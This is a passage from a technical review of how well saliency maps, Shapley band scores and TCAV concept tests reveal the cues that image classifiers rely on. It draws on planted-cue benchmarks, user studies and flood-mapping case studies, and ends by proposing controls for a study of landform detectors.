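Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made 100,000 images by pasting an object, such as a dog or backpack, at a random place in a photograph of a scene, such as a bedroom or corn field. Each of the ten object types appears in each of the ten scene types. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both networks on images with the object removed or the scene replaced by grey.

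| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be correct 10% of the time. A dog is therefore essential to the object network but almost irrelevant to the scene network, so a saliency map should give it much more importance for the object network. Of the saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks. Guided backpropagation barely changed in a related test, where the dog's edges stayed visible regardless of how much the dog mattered.

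In that test, every training image of a bamboo forest contained a dog, as did every image of some other kinds of scene. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in one to six of the ten kinds of scene, but by at most two points when they appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM followed this pattern better than the other saliency methods.

Yang and Kim also looked for false alarms, where a map marks something that doesn't matter. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the scene network's output almost unchanged. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did fairly well, but in over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the dog much more attribution than the part of the scene it covered. Yang and Kim suspect the cause is multiplying attributions by the input image, as integrated gradients does in effect.

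Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct. If one part of the dog adds 3 to a score and another part subtracts 3, the dog leaves the output unchanged even though the network responds to both parts. Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, so a faithful map would show only the part that adds 3.

Their good results for Grad-CAM also come from a favourable case, because all their networks were ResNet-50s, which have the pooled design that Hsu and Li's VGG16 lacks.

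### When either of two cues would be enough

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a small network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network also got 97% right on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

The researchers made saliency maps with 15 methods and compared them with a mask that covered only the background. For 13 of the methods, the average SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70, while a random map scored almost zero. They conclude that the maps can reveal this kind of fault.

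VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, the two methods that had done well in ROAR, scored only 0.08 and 0.06. They scored highest, at 0.98 and 0.89, when the researchers weighted the mask by each method's own map of the empty background. This second comparison is lenient because it scores each method partly against its own output. An edge detector would probably score well too, because it would outline the same bamboo stems with or without the dog.

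In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute that the mask is correct. They trained a network on the same images and found that it did well on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on both together. A map that marked the dog could therefore be correct. The 97% shows that bamboo is enough for the label "dog", but not that the network uses only bamboo. Zhou and colleagues add that cutting the dog out of a map leaves a dog-shaped hole, so a map that marks only the background could also mean that the network uses the dog's outline.

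Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to the dogs Yang and Kim planted in their images, since a network could recognise a bamboo forest from the bamboo alone. Accuracy fell when Yang and Kim removed the dog, which partly answers this. Zhou and colleagues reply that the altered images are unlike the training images, which could itself cause errors. But when the training images had dogs in all ten kinds of scene, a forest without a dog was just as unfamiliar, and accuracy fell by only two points. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain falls of 14 points or more.

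### Making the cue the only useful information

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem in their own tests by making the original content useless. They took photographs of two bird species that are hard to tell apart and gave each one a positive or negative label at random. Then they added a cue to every image with a positive label. The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the cue should be right half the time. With 200 test images, the chance that it would get at least 95% right by luck is

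$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,0.5^{200} \approx 10^{-44}$$

A network that does this well must be using the cue. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70 passed the 95% mark.

They used five cues: a watermark, a stripe of random pixels, a stripe of altered colour, a darkened centre and a blurred border. For each map, they added up the attributions, ignoring signs, and calculated the share that fell in the region where the cue could appear. They counted this whole region even in images without the cue, because a network may correctly use the absence of a watermark as evidence for a negative label.

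The share should be close to 100% whatever the size of the region. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would score about 40% on those regions, so SHAP was roughly halfway between random and perfect. Its success depended strongly on the cue.

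Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement during training, as the networks got better at using the cue. SHAP's share rose steadily for watermarks. For other combinations of method and cue, the share rose very little or fluctuated. They also varied how visible the cues were, for example with watermark letters between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP marked the larger watermarks more strongly, but people need the most help with cues they can hardly see.

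The score is strict, though. Suppose a cue covers 5% of an image and its pixels have ten times the attribution of the other pixels. Its share is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 34\%$$

A reader would spot the cue at once, even though the map scores far below 100%. Low scores are therefore less worrying for small watermarks than for blur or a change of colour over a large region.

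### Why tags stand out and tints do not

Adebayo and colleagues found a similar divide in a 2022 study. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, always in a single class. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could mark the tag and the stripes, but all four were poor at showing that a network relied on the blur.

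One reason is that the methods divide importance among pixels. Suppose a network's dune score gets 5 points from the overall tint of an image and 2 points from a small dune that covers 500 of the image's 50,176 pixels. If a map divides the points evenly, each pixel gets about 0.0001 for the tint, and each dune pixel gets another 0.004 for the dune. The dune pixels are about 40 times as strong as the others, so the map shows a red dune on a blue background. A reader would conclude that the network recognises the dune, even though the map's values are correct and adding them up would show that most of the score comes from the tint.

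Blur is also harder to identify because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels. Even a map that marks the whole background can't show whether the network used the background's blur, its colour or the objects in it. Haze or a seasonal tint in a satellite image would pose the same problem. A black strip along the edge of an image would be more like the hospital tag, because it occupies its own area that a map can mark.

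Gravel between dunes is an intermediate case. It has a location, so a faithful map could mark it, but it may cover so much of the image that each pixel is marked only faintly. If the cue is the desert's general colour and the dunes share it, the map's red and blue could not separate the cue from the dunes.

In the volcanic-deformation case described earlier, the maps highlighted misleading patterns that nobody had planted. This case is more realistic than a test with a hospital tag, but there is weaker evidence that the maps showed a real flaw in the model.

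### Maps that mark a tag the network ignores

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues also added the tag to images and made saliency maps for them with a normal network, which ignored the tag. The table gives the SSIM between each map and a mask of the tag, first for the network that relied on the tag and then for the normal network.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
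| Plain gradients | 0.65; 0.56 | 0.51; 0.42 | 0.71; 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66; 0.53 | 0.49; 0.48 | 0.76; 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67; 0.46 | 0.47; 0.41 | 0.79; 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81; 0.61 | 0.76; 0.63 | 0.88; 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation has some of the highest scores even for the network that ignored the tag, so its high scores in the left-hand figures don't show that it is the best detector of tags. On dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it. The largest gap between the two networks' scores was 0.21, for integrated gradients on hand X-rays. Several other gaps are too small to help a reader much if they have only one network.

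Part of the explanation may be that a tag has sharp edges, which some methods mark regardless of what the network has learned. A label or a strip of missing data on a satellite image also has sharp edges. If a saliency map marks one, the sensible response is to add it to other images and see whether the network classifies them differently. This test shows whether the network relies on a cue that someone has noticed, and the map still helps by drawing attention to the cue.

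### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues used images without the tag, to represent someone who doesn't suspect a cue. They made saliency maps of these images for a network that relied on the tag and for a normal network, then measured how similar the two maps were. If the maps are alike, such a person can't use them to detect the fault.

The SSIM was between 0.32 and 0.42 for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. By their rule of thumb, however, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of these maps differed between the networks. There is no comparison between two normal networks, whose maps would also differ to some extent, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag.

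The conclusion is probably right for a simpler reason. An untagged image has no tag for the map to mark, so even a perfectly faithful map may look ordinary. Someone with only one network also has no second map to compare it with.

This meaning of "unknown" is narrow, because a person may not suspect a cue even when it is in the images they inspect. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag had this kind of fault, and its map marked the tag. If nearly every dune image contains the same gravel, anyone who inspects maps of dune images will encounter it. They still have to notice the red gravel, which is harder if it is faint, and interpret it correctly.

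*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for this ability that can be used to compare all types of explanation. But even if the maps contain enough information to distinguish a faulty network from a normal one, a person may not be able to see it.

### Whether people reject a faulty network

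In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and one kind of saliency map. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Map | Normal network, median rating | Network relying on backgrounds, median rating |
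|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the ratings moved in the right direction. Most participants also noticed that the faulty network's maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the network, and the researchers describe the group as uncertain. Integrated gradients did not change the median rating.

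Participants rejected a network trained on partly wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 for the three kinds of map. They said they relied mainly on its predictions, which were visibly wrong. A network with a shortcut is harder to reject because its predictions look right, so people have only the maps as a reason to doubt it.

The maps may not have helped much with the wrong labels anyway. In a separate test, the team flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs. For each method, maps of a mislabelled image looked much like maps of the same image from a network trained with the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Maps of the training images might similarly fail to reveal hills mislabelled as volcanoes in a landform dataset.

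The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. Participants who saw only the predictions gave the faulty network a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a 3 and the normal network a 4, also with or without the warning, so the maps made people more cautious about the faulty network but didn't lead them to reject it.

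Only the group that received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. It needs examples of that concept, so it helps most when someone already suspects the cue. Participants who used TCAV without the warning gave the faulty network a 3.

### Predicting what the network will do

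*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier and more encouraging study, in which Ribeiro and co-workers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after they saw its saliency maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the fault was obvious and the classifier had only two classes, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

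Their own study tested whether maps help people predict a network's output on new images, which is a reasonable test of whether people understand the network. They trained a VGG16, the same design as Hsu and Li's, to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. For each of 14 new images, 64 participants predicted whether the network would report a cat or a horse. They could study 12 similar images and the network's answers for them. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the new image.

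Participants who saw saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't ($p = 0.045$), a difference of less than one question out of 14. The maps didn't make participants more confident, and showing the network's scores for each class had no significant effect.

Even 60.7% is a low score for these 14 images. The network had correctly reported the animal in six, missed it in four and reported an animal that wasn't there in four. Always answering "yes" would have been right on 10, or 71%. Participants didn't know this, but the comparison shows how little they could predict. Over both groups, they were right on 79% of the images with a correct report, 47% of those with a false report and 37% of those with a missed animal.

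The maps had a much stronger effect on what participants thought the network used. Of the features participants named, 84% had a definite location, such as ears, legs and outlines, when they had maps, compared with 55% when they didn't. Participants without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may lead people to overlook properties such as contrast and lighting, because these belong to the whole image and usually don't appear as highlighted regions.

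This could mislead people trying to understand the dune classifier. If the classifier relied on haze or overall colour, a reader without a map might consider the lighting, while a reader with a map might look only at the crests. The study shows only that the maps changed what people named, not that they misled people in this way, because nobody knew which properties its network used.

Participants may also have identified the right features without knowing how much each one mattered. A map can mark a horse's legs and tail without showing whether the network would still detect a horse whose legs are hidden behind a fence. Likewise, a map that marks a crater's rim and shadow doesn't show whether the network would detect a crater in a new image with only a rim.

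### Useful maps and faithful maps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often had no effect or even made it worse. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little influence.

The task mattered more. In some studies, participants judged the AI, for example by predicting its output or finding its biases. In others, they judged the image with the AI's help, as a geographer might when deciding whether a round depression is a crater. The maps helped less often when people judged the image, and usually only when the AI was right. When people judged the AI, the maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong.

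This pattern is a problem for a geographer using a crater detector, because a map that helps when the detector is right offers little protection against its mistakes. Müller also cites studies in which maps increased people's trust without improving their decisions, and others in which people accepted wrong predictions uncritically.

Automated scores don't settle which maps are useful. Müller notes that they typically disagree with the results of user studies, whether they measure faithfulness to the model or overlap with the areas people consider important. Faithfulness still matters, because an unfaithful map can mislead even a careful reader. But a faithful map can be too faint, complicated or vague to help. It can also mislead, as the exact map of the dune image with 5 points of tint would have done.

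Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, reports a similar limit. In tests with users, saliency maps were sufficient to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Fel suggests that the networks may process images too differently from people, or that the maps may give too little information because they show which parts of an image influence a network but not what it detects there.

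Most of this evidence comes from photographs of familiar things, and Müller found limited evidence on how results depend on the images and the viewers. A trained image analyst may do better than the participants in these studies, because someone who knows how dunes form could recognise gravel as a poor cue sooner than a layperson. But the analyst could also think of a plausible geological reason for the network to use gravel.

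## Evidence from comparing explanations with expert knowledge

After seeing a saliency map, an expert can usually find a reason for whatever it highlights. Writing down the expected answer first makes this harder. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (Lee and Li, 2026) applies this approach to networks that map floods from satellite data. (Wenwen Li also co-wrote the 2023 study of natural features.) Its framework, ADAGE, checks whether a network relied on the bands that remote-sensing specialists would expect it to use. The resulting score still measures only plausibility, but anyone can recompute it.

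### Scoring groups of bands

The networks label every pixel of an image, so each pixel has its own class scores. In the first of two case studies, the input has six bands: two radar, three visible and one near-infrared. Specialists know that radar passes through cloud and near-infrared gets through thin cloud better than visible light. This knowledge is about kinds of sensor, so Lee and Li group the bands into radar, visible and near-infrared, and score each group as a whole.

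The scores are Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP. The software runs the network with every combination of groups present or absent, and records how much a pixel's water score changes when a group joins. If $F$ is the set of all groups, $S$ a combination without group $g$, and $f(S)$ the water score with only the groups in $S$ present, the value of $g$ is

$$\phi_g = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{g\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{g\}) - f(S)\big]$$

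The fraction makes this an average over all the orders the groups could join in. Suppose the water score is 0 with no groups present, 3 with radar alone, 2 with near-infrared alone and 4 with both, and adding visible light never changes the score. Radar adds 3 if it joins before near-infrared and 2 if it joins after, so its value is 2.5. Near-infrared adds 2 if it joins before radar and 1 if it joins after, so its value is 1.5. Visible light's value is 0.

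A network can't normally run with a band missing, so Lee and Li fill absent bands with their average values. They justify this by assuming that the groups of bands are independent and that the network is roughly linear. They warn that the results are approximate. The groups are not independent, since open water is dark in both radar and near-infrared.

### The score for one pixel

When the network correctly labels a pixel as water under cloud, the expected set is radar alone. But if the pixel's near-infrared reflectance is below 0.2, which Lee and Li take as a sign of thin cloud, the expected set also includes near-infrared.

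They then compare the ranking of the groups with the expected set, using a score from research on search engines. Let $r_i$ be the group in place $i$, $G$ the expected set, and $P(i)$ the share of the first $i$ groups that belong to $G$. The score is

$$\mathrm{AP@}k = \frac{1}{\min(|G|,k)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P(i)\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_i \in G]$$

and mAP@k is its average over all the pixels. If only radar is expected, a pixel's score depends on radar's rank and on $k$, the number of places that count.

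| Rank of radar | Score if $k=1$ | Score if $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1/2 |
| Third | 0 | 1/3 |

Lee and Li set $k$ to the number of expected groups, so the middle column applies. They use ranks because the Shapley values are approximate, but a small error can still change the score when two groups are nearly tied. If radar has a value of 2.5 and near-infrared rises from 2.4 to 2.6, the score drops from 1 to 0.

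Because both radar and near-infrared are expected, $k$ is 2. The score is 1 if visible light ranks last, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.25 if it ranks first. A random ranking of the groups would score an average of 33% on the radar-only test and 58% on this one.

### Water under cloud

The first case study used 900 pairs of radar and optical images from 18 floods between 2016 and 2020. Lee and Li trained five network designs ten times each and evaluated them only in cloud-covered areas. In the table, accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between predicted and labelled water divided by their combined area. Agreement is mAP@k. All figures are percentages, and those after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs.

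| Network | IoU | Agreement, radar expected | Agreement, radar and near-infrared expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 84.0 ± 0.8 | 78.4 ± 13.4 | 98.2 ± 1.7 |
| U-Net++ | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 77.9 ± 15.5 | 99.2 ± 0.9 |
| SegFormer | 83.6 ± 1.2 | 54.7 ± 24.4 | 98.8 ± 1.4 |
| PyramidMamba | 85.7 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 11.2 | 95.7 ± 2.3 |
| SMAGNet | 85.3 ± 0.8 | 90.9 ± 10.3 | 99.3 ± 0.8 |

The five designs are about equally accurate but differ widely on the radar-only test. SMAGNet, which Lee and Li designed themselves, has the highest agreement. It is clearly ahead of SegFormer, but its lead of about 7 points over PyramidMamba could be due to chance because each was run only ten times.

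The radar-only test may also penalise a network for using near-infrared where specialists would recommend it. As printed, the test's rule covers every cloudy pixel, including those under thin cloud. A network that ranks near-infrared first and radar second on a thin-cloud pixel would score 0 on the radar-only test and 1 on the second test. SegFormer scored 98.8% on the second test, so it ranked visible light last on at least 97.6% of the thin-cloud pixels. Its use of near-infrared on these pixels may partly explain its low radar-only score.

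Explanations also differed between networks trained with the same design, data and settings. Lee and Li compared three such networks, whose flood maps looked alike. In one, radar contributed most to nearly all the correct water pixels. In another, near-infrared contributed most to about 20% of them. In the third, visible light also contributed most to roughly 10% or more, including pixels under thick cloud.

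Lee and Li attribute these differences to chance in training, such as the random starting weights. Krell and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained networks on correlated climate data. An agreement score therefore describes the particular trained network that was tested. Someone who picks SMAGNet for its average of 91% would still need to test the copy they plan to use.

### Flooded fields and flooded towns

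The second case study used 8,879 pairs of radar images from 18 floods between 2016 and 2023. The bands form five groups. Two contain the strength of the radar echo before and after the flood, one for each polarisation. Two contain coherence, which measures how well the signals from different satellite passes match and drops when buildings flood. The fifth is a map of human settlements.

Here the expected sets come from the rules that produced the training labels. The rule for open land used echo strength, and the rule for towns used coherence and the settlement map. Human experts labelled the test images. The table shows percentages averaged over ten runs.

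| Region | Network | Open land: IoU | Open land: agreement | Towns: IoU | Towns: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weihui | U-Net | 84.1 | 99.9 | 27.4 | 85.2 |
| Weihui | U-Net++ | 83.6 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 88.2 |
| Weihui | SegFormer | 80.3 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 79.8 |
| Jubba | U-Net | 81.0 | 99.5 | 53.0 | 90.5 |
| Jubba | U-Net++ | 82.2 | 100.0 | 51.8 | 91.4 |
| Jubba | SegFormer | 80.0 | 100.0 | 52.4 | 83.0 |
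| Nova Kakhovka | U-Net | 43.4 | 99.3 | 48.4 | 93.4 |
| Nova Kakhovka | U-Net++ | 43.2 | 99.5 | 46.9 | 92.4 |
| Nova Kakhovka | SegFormer | 41.3 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 92.8 |

A random ranking would average about 33% for open land and 48% for towns. The open-land comparison is close to a test with a known answer, because the networks learned from labels calculated from echo strength by a rule. Agreement above 99% is good evidence that Shapley values for band groups can recover a simple rule.

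But the score covers only correct predictions. In Nova Kakhovka, agreement was above 99% even though nearly half of the pixels that the networks labelled as flooded open land were mislabelled. Lee and Li leave out errors because it's hard to say how an expert would expect an error to be explained. That is reasonable, but a bad rule is most likely to show up in the errors. For example, tarmac reflects radar away from the satellite much as water does, so a network could mistake a runway for a flood while relying on the expected bands.

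In the towns of Weihui, the networks found only 24–32% of the flooded pixels, so the agreement score gives no information about most of them. Across the three regions, Lee and Li found no clear relationship between accuracy and agreement in towns.

They conclude that the networks only partly followed the labelling rule for towns. But they also explain that flooding can make the radar echo from a town much stronger, because the signal bounces between the water and the walls. A network that ranks echo strength highly would then be using known physics, but it would lose points because the expected set leaves out echo strength.

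### Interpreting low and high agreement

Lee and Li suggest that when an accurate network's explanations agree poorly with expert knowledge, the network may have learned either a shortcut or a useful pattern that experts didn't know about. They suspect a shortcut in the training run where visible light ranked first under thick cloud. Visible light can't show the water there, but thick cloud and floods often occur together.

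A faulty explanation could produce the same ranking. Suppose a pixel lies under thick cloud, which is bright in both visible light and near-infrared. The network detects the cloud from this combination and computes a water score of 3 from radar alone. When the software replaces the visible-light values with their average, the near-infrared is still bright. The pixel now looks more like vegetation, which is bright in near-infrared but not in visible light, so the network subtracts 8 from the score.

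Near-infrared therefore changes the score by −8 if it joins before visible light and by 0 if it joins after, so its average value is −4. Visible light adds 0 or 8, for an average of 4, and radar has a value of 3. Visible light ranks first, so the agreement score is 0, even though the network handled the cloud sensibly and relied on radar. The error comes from filling in one group as if it were independent of the others, which creates a cloud that appears in only one group.

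Testing the network on images of dry land under thick cloud could help distinguish these causes. It should predict water there if it uses cloud as a sign of flooding, but not if it uses visible light only to recognise cloud.

High agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. A program that ignored the network and always ranked radar first would score 100% on the radar-only test. Lee and Li acknowledge that their score lacks a solid theoretical basis as an absolute measure, but say it can be used to compare models. Such a comparison is fair only if the explanations are about equally faithful for each model.

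### Where and what

ADAGE shows which kind of sensor influenced a pixel's label, but not which part of the image did, because the software replaces a whole band at once. A saliency map shows which part of the image mattered, but not what the network used there. If the map marks a crater's rim, the network may have used the ring shape, the shadow or the colour of the rock, and an expert's outline of the rim would match the map equally well in all three cases. This matters because a network that relies on shadow could fail when the sun is high, and one that relies on colour could fail on different rock.

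*What's in an Earth Embedding?* reports this problem with location encoders. To make a map, the researchers took the encoder's numbers for a place, subtracted its numbers for the north pole as a stand-in for "nowhere", and compared the result with each patch of an image of that place. The maps of cities were hard to interpret directly, so the team took 50 images around each of four cities, cropped the highlighted areas and used a second network to group similar crops. The groups included roundabouts in European cities, and suburban housing and large storage sites in American ones. This gives a better idea of what the highlighted areas contain, but doesn't show which of their properties matter.

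The team found its desert maps even harder to read, perhaps partly because of how the software displays them. It rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so a desert whose patches score between 0.300 and 0.302 gets the same range of colours as a forest whose patches score between 0.1 and 0.5. The pattern on the desert map could then be little more than noise. A map of a dune field could have the same problem, and printing the original range beside the map would reveal it.

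The paper also describes locations in words, using a list of about 200 geographical terms. For the Sahara, one encoder (GeoCLIP) gave terms such as "desert" and "wadi", while another (SatCLIP) gave "orchard" and "butte". A geographer would reject "orchard", but the error may come from the separate text model that the researchers had to train to match words to SatCLIP's numerical output. GeoCLIP did not need such a model.

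### Testing for a named concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, the concept test that some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants used, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a crater classifier uses shadow, a researcher would collect images of shadows and a set of random images, run both through the network and record the values at one layer. The researcher would then train a linear classifier on those values to separate the two sets. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary and points towards the shadow images.

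The next step measures how the crater score $h$ changes when the layer's values $a$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

If the layer has two values, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. The TCAV score is the share of crater images for which $S$ is positive, so it is 0.8 if $S$ is positive for 80 out of 100 images. The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that barely raises the crater score in every image gets a TCAV score of 1, higher than a concept that raises the crater score strongly in 80% of images.

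Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a misleading result for "dotted", and "striped" was consistently the most important remaining concept.

To compare TCAV with saliency maps, they also trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They measured how much each network depended on the caption by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

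Fifty people then looked at integrated-gradients and SmoothGrad maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The maps could show where the picture and the caption were, since these were in different places, but did not make clear how much each one mattered.

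### Concept tests on aerial images

Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, applied TCAV to networks that predict household income in Paris and liveability in 13 Dutch cities. They defined seven concepts from French land-cover images: water, natural vegetation, agriculture, hard surfaces, and sparse, medium and dense housing. The networks first learned to place images with similar income or liveability close together. With this training, the networks explained 65% of the variation in income on test images, up from 55% without it. They explained 49% of the variation in liveability, which the training did not improve.

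The Paris network associated hard surfaces and medium housing with low to middle incomes, and vegetation with higher incomes. Moving the network's internal values towards vegetation raised its predictions most in areas where income or liveability was already high. Obadic and colleagues interpret this as a difference between rural and urban areas, because access to nature is scarcer in urban areas and so more valuable there.

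This is plausible, but the calculation may create some of the pattern. Obadic and colleagues replace the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradient by the size of the internal values. The network's final step is linear, so the plain gradient just before that step is the same for every image. Most of the paper's other concept results are from that point. If the vegetation result is too, the differences between rich and poor areas come entirely from the multiplication. Plotting the result without the multiplication would show whether this happened.

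Obadic and colleagues point out that concepts are also harder to define for satellite images than for photographs. Objects lose their shape at coarse resolution, and studies may differ on how green an area must be to count as forest. A "crater rim" might be a ridge with visible boulders in one dataset and a ring one pixel wide in another.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept vectors can also be inconsistent between layers, depend on where the concept appears in the image, and become entangled with each other. Entanglement is a particular problem for craters, because example images of rims usually contain shadows. The "rim" vector would then partly measure shadow, so a high TCAV score for "rim" could reflect the model's sensitivity to rims, shadows or both. The paper recommends testing several layers and checking whether related concepts depend on each other as expected.

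Simulated images might help, because a simulator can move the sun without changing the crater. *PiCo* (2026) uses simulations of light travelling through three-dimensional scenes to find vectors for physical properties in large, general-purpose Earth-observation models. *ConEx* (2026) builds saliency maps from concept vectors to try to show both which concepts a model uses and where they appear in the image. For a crater, it could produce one map for the rim and another for the shadow, but the two maps would be hard to tell apart if the vectors were entangled.

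## Controls for a test on natural feature detectors

Hsu and Li published their data and code, so another team could rerun their study with controls that help determine whether a map is wrong or the network relies on context. The most useful control measures, without a saliency map, how much the network depends on the dunes and how much it depends on the ground. The team can then check whether each map agrees with that measurement.

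Most of the controls below adapt published work. Adebayo's team proposed the randomised network and the planted mark, Yang and Kim pasted objects into new scenes, Klotz and colleagues scored random maps, and Krell's team suggested comparing retrained networks. Ecologists already split their data by region. This report suggests the centre blob, the blind scoring, the shadow test and this combination of controls, though other fields may well use something similar.

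### Swapping the dunes and the ground

The dataset has a box around each feature, but a box around a dune also contains ground, so someone would have to trace the dunes in the roughly 100 dune images. The team would make three altered versions of each image: the dunes moved onto other ground, the dunes replaced with more of the original gravel, and the other ground alone. It would record the log-odds of "dunes" for the original and all three altered versions. All three saliency methods should also explain these log-odds, so that every result concerns the same quantity.

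The table gives invented log-odds for five networks. All five give "dunes" a probability of 0.98 on the original image, so they can't be told apart by their outputs on that image.

| What the network does | Dunes on gravel | Dunes on other ground | Gravel alone | Other ground alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the dunes | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Uses only the gravel | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| Adds up both | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
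| Accepts either | 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Needs both | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The team needs all four versions because fewer could mislead. If it only removed the dunes, a network that can use either cue would look the same as one that uses only gravel. If it only changed the ground, the same network would look like one that uses only dunes.

In the table, hiding either the dunes or the gravel lowers the log-odds by 6 for the network that requires both features, so a faithful occlusion map should mark both. For the network that requires only one, the map should be weak everywhere unless the patch covers both at once.

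Cutting and pasting leaves seams, and the network might respond to those. The team can measure this by making edits that shouldn't matter, such as moving the dunes onto similar gravel from the same desert. If these edits shift the log-odds by 3, then a shift of 3 after moving the dunes onto different ground could come from the editing alone. The team should also try several kinds of new ground, because a plain taken from crater images could itself be a cue for "crater".

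### Networks with a known answer

Before trusting a saliency method on the original network, the team should test whether the method can tell dunes from gravel on images like these. To do this, the team could train two extra networks from the same pretrained VGG16 on data that leave only one useful cue.

For the ground network, the team would randomly give each dune image one of two labels, then tint the ground in every image that got the first label. As in Zhou's tests, only the planted cue would then predict the label. For the dune network, the team would paste the features of all eight classes onto the same set of grounds, so that the ground carries no information about the class. The swap test should confirm that each network learned the intended cue.

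A faithful method should mark mainly the ground for one network and mainly the dunes for the other, even on the same image. If it marks the dunes for both, red dunes on its map of the original network are not evidence that the network uses dunes. The same applies to red ground if the method marks the ground for both. A tint spread over a large area can look faint, so the team should add up the attributions inside and outside the traced outline as well as look at the colours.

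The white square from the planted-cue tests makes an easier check, once the team has confirmed that the network uses it. A saliency method that misses the square is unlikely to reveal gravel. If the method also marks the square for a normal network, it can't show which network relies on the square.

### Scoring maps without knowing their source

Hsu and Li's pass rates would mean more beside the pass rates of maps that contain no information about the network. For each test image, judges could score eight maps in random order:

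- the occlusion, Grad-CAM and integrated-gradients maps of the trained network
- the same three kinds of map for a network with random weights
- a smoothed map of random numbers
- a fixed round blob in the centre of the image

One control is a blob that always marks the middle of the image, because people who collect images of landforms tend to put the landform near the middle. If the blob passed the "important region" test on 70% of images, integrated gradients, at 87%, would be 17 percentage points above it, out of a possible 30. Grad-CAM, at 58%, would do worse than the blob.

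The randomised network's maps should pass about as often as the blob or the random map. If its integrated-gradients maps still passed on 80% of images, most of the 87% pass rate would come from the images and the method rather than what the network learned. The team could also score maps from the pretrained network before its landform training in the same way.

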